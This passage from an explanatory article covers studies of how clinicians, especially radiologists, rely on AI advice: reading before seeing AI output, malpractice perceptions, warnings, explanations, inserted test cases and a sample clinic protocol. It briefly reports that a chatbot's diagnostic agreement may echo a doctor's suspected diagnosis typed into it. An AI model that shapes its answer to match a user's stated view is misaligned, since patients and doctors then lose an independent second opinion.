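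Among the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other radiologists. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that answering first made the radiologists follow the AI less often in general, without making them much better at telling when it was wrong.

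Those who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results, or about one in twenty of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90%), so they under-relied on it, refusing many corrections that would have helped. They also found the AI useful on only 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the other group, though this difference could be due to chance too. Answering first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

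People seem less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people had disagreed with an AI. The odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. At that rate, if people at one confidence level switched half the time, those one level higher would switch about 37% of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the group was small.

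People do sometimes accept a correct second opinion. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of air leaking around a lung with AI as a second reader. One possible reason for the difference is that the specialists had a single urgent question to reconsider, whereas the veterinary radiologists had just completed a list of 33.

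There is little good evidence on whether doctors using current language models do better when they diagnose before seeing the AI's suggestions. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares junior specialists who diagnosed before seeing an AI's suggestions with residents who used the AI throughout. The two groups also differed in training, so any difference in their results is hard to attribute to when they used the AI.

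The AI's opinion should also be independent of the person's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) is about clinicians' influence on AI. If a doctor types her suspected diagnosis into a chatbot before asking for its opinion, its agreement may partly reflect her own view. She can avoid this by writing her diagnosis where the model can't see it.

### How jurors judge a doctor who reads twice

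As described earlier, mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had overruled a correct AI. Bernstein's group tested whether reading a scan first without AI reduces that penalty in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (March 2026). In the study, 282 people read about a patient with a suspected stroke. An AI correctly flagged his brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage.

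AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient in the version of the case where the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result, 52.9% did, nearly the same share as when the radiologist used no AI at all.

An independent first reading therefore removed most of the legal penalty for disagreeing with the AI, at least in this hypothetical case. This weakens the legal incentive to follow the AI, which could matter as much as any effect on anchoring. Bernstein told AJMC that practices would have to weigh this protection against longer reading times.

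Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the researchers did not examine why jurors reacted as they did. Two readings may look more careful than one. If so, a radiologist who rushed through the first reading would get the same protection as one who took it seriously. It is also unknown whether reading twice helps a radiologist in court when the AI has missed the problem too, which is when people converge on its misses.

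Patients may also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants found it more reassuring when a doctor reached a diagnosis before consulting the AI.

### Warnings, training and rewards

Earlier sections showed that warnings help with some AI errors, such as those in the tissue task, but not with others, such as a writing assistant's bias. One reason warnings don't help more may be that people often already know roughly how unreliable the AI is. In the first of Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings, people who weren't told the AI's error rate later estimated it at 22%, close to the actual 17%. They still misclassified 29% of the samples on which the AI was always wrong. They knew roughly how often it failed but not on which samples, and a stated error rate doesn't tell people that either.

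Training could show people where an AI tends to fail. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians practise on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, but it does not test whether this training works. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early became less willing to follow it, but they warn that a bad first impression can also make people reject good advice.

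Rewarding accuracy may help in some tasks. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could consult an AI that was usually wrong. Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without a reward, people with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people consulted the AI less, were more accurate and said "I don't know" somewhat more often. But a bonus did not solve the problem for the DeepMind raters.

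### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Many people seem to treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, though in principle it should help them spot bad reasoning. In the meal experiment, the people who were right on only 8% of the cases the AI got wrong had all seen an explanation. Vicente and Matute also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which pooled many experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed when working with AI.

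The form of an AI's explanation can affect how many mistakes people make when the AI is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made tutoring decisions with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its written reasoning made more mistakes than those who did not, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. This fits the DeepMind result that showing people evidence without a verdict did no clear harm.

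*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice and found that changing the display can also change how often people follow the AI without making them better judges of it. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding introduced about twice as many errors as it removed. That ratio depends partly on how often the AI was right, since an accurate AI makes few errors for people to override.

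Displays of uncertainty look more promising if they tell people when to ignore the AI. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes mammogram software that sorts its results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment of the uncertain ones. In results presented in December 2026, sensitivity was above 90% with this software, compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and the overall ability to distinguish cancer from healthy cases did not differ significantly from unaided reading, and the researchers want larger studies.

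Those results don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. Such a display can help only with errors where the AI's confidence is low. If the AI labels a cancer as normal with high confidence, the display gives the radiologist an extra reason to agree. Routing by confidence, which DeepMind tested, has the same limitation.

### Test cases with known answers

At many airports, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener sees a message that the threat was a test if she stops the bag, or that she missed a threat if she lets it through. The practice, called *threat image projection*, measures how many threats screeners find and reminds them what threats look like.

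An employer could do the same with AI-assisted work, but it would have to use test cases that the AI gets wrong. If the AI flags the inserted gun, a screener can pass the test just by agreeing with it. A hospital, for example, could use old scans with confirmed cancers that its software missed.

The main reason to insert test cases is that real errors are too rare to measure in any other way. The number of AI-wrong cases needed to estimate a catch rate is approximately

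number needed = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the catch rate is near 40% and the employer wants to know it to within 10 percentage points, the employer needs 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.01, or about 92, cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, finding 92 errors would take about 4,600 ordinary cases. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for all 4,600, since nobody knows in advance which ones the AI got wrong. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple both the number of errors and the number of ordinary cases needed.

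Inserting 92 known errors avoids most of this work. Immediate feedback could also help people unlearn a false rule they picked up from the AI, and making errors more common might help people notice them. But no trial seems to have tested whether inserted cases help people stay independent of an AI.

Test cases take time, and a hospital must keep the results out of real patients' records. People may also learn to recognise test cases. A radiologist who notices that an image is old will look harder, so the measured catch rate will be too high. Test cases can also make people overcautious. A screener who stops every bag will pass every test, so the employer must also track false alarms.

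### Scheduled work without AI

Regular unaided work is meant to prevent deskilling. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when their workload was low. The advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that the same practice would preserve a radiologist's or programmer's judgment.

No trial appears to have randomly assigned people who work with AI to different amounts of practice without it and then measured their skills. The evidence from the colonoscopy studies is indirect and mixed. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing some procedures without AI, but only the Polish doctors' unaided results got worse.

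The Boeing 747 study suggests that people should practise the mental tasks that automation normally handles, since the pilots struggled mainly with those and not with controlling the aircraft. A radiologist's unaided sessions should therefore include searching the whole image and deciding what to do, because the software's marks make those tasks easier. A programmer might work out what a function should do before an assistant writes it.

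Working without AI can also deprive people of its benefits. If screening with AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, then radiologists who read 1,000 mammograms without it for practice would miss that cancer. Practising on old cases avoids this problem. So does having a radiologist read each new scan before checking the AI's result, but people may put less effort into a first reading when they know that help is coming.

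### A protocol for one screening clinic

Suppose a clinic has four radiologists and screens 20,000 women a year, of whom 120 have cancer. One radiologist reads each mammogram with software that marks suspicious areas. The software marks 100 of the cancers and leaves 20 unmarked. These figures and the results below are invented.

The experiments don't settle whether answering before seeing the AI's output improves final decisions, so the clinic runs its own test. A computer randomly selects half of the mammograms. Before the AI's marks appear on these, the radiologist records whether she would recall the woman and where she sees a problem. For the other half, she sees the marks from the start. The system records the time of each entry, which would also document an independent reading in a lawsuit.

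**Logging disagreements.** When a radiologist's first answer differs from the software's, the clinic sends the mammogram to a colleague, who sees both opinions without knowing which came from the software. The clinic does this even if the radiologist has since changed her mind, because her first answer may have been correct. If the radiologist and the software initially disagree on 6% of 10,000 mammograms a year, the colleague has 600 to review, which takes ten hours at a minute each.

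Once biopsies or later screenings show who was right, the clinic sorts the disagreements into the four outcomes described in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

| First answer | Software | Radiologist's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | She caught an error |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | She adopted an error |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | The software helped her |
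| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | She refused useful help |

If radiologists reject the software's useful help much more often than they adopt its errors, they are holding too firmly to their first answers, and telling them to be more sceptical would make things worse. The log can't show whether a radiologist relied on the software when the two agreed from the start. It also can't identify cancers that both missed until the women are diagnosed, perhaps a year or two later.

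**Estimating the catch rate.** With only 20 unmarked cancers a year, the clinic would need more than four years to collect 92, so it instead inserts 184 old mammograms with cancers that the software fails to mark. Each radiologist reads 46 of these, about one in every 110 of her mammograms. The clinic would probably have to share a library of such cases with other clinics, and check after each software update that the new version still misses them.

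The radiologists read half of the test cases before seeing the software's output and the other half with the output visible from the start. Suppose these are the results after a year.

| Answer | Cancers found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before seeing the software's output | 55 of 92 | 60% |
| Final answer on the same cases | 48 of 92 | 52% |
| Answer with the software's output shown from the start | 37 of 92 | 40% |

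The margin of error for a difference between two separate sets of 92 cases is about 14 points. The 20-point gap between 60% and 40% is therefore good evidence that seeing the software's output from the start makes radiologists miss cancers, but the 12-point gap between 52% and 40% could be due to chance. Each radiologist's rate would be uncertain by about 20 points, so the clinic should use individual results for feedback, not to rank staff.

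**Changing the workflow.** The clinic should decide before the year begins what it will do with each result. A clear gap like the one above is a reason to consider having radiologists read every mammogram before they see the software's marks, but the clinic also has to check how this affects the cancers that the software marks. Suppose reading first makes radiologists miss two more of those 100 cancers a year because they cling to their first answers. If only final answers count, detection of the 20 unmarked cancers rises from 40% to 52%. That is about 2.4 more cancers found, so the clinic gains almost nothing overall. If the colleague upholds every correct first answer, detection rises to 60%, or four more cancers found. A colleague who also accepts the software's correct marks could prevent some of the two extra misses. The clinic should therefore adopt reading first mainly if it keeps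 the colleague's review.

If instead the accuracy of the radiologists' first answers fell from 60% one year to 40% the next on similar cases, they might be losing skill, making less effort or learning the software's errors. The clinic could then have them read old mammograms with the software off and give them feedback after each case. A quick recovery would suggest they had been making less effort, while errors concentrated in the areas the software neglects would suggest they had learned its errors.

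If radiologists found only 20% of the test cancers that the software misses, with or without seeing its output, they would be missing the rest because they can't see them, not because the software misleads them. Changing the order of reading would not fix that. The clinic would need a different check, such as another type of scan or a second model that makes different mistakes.
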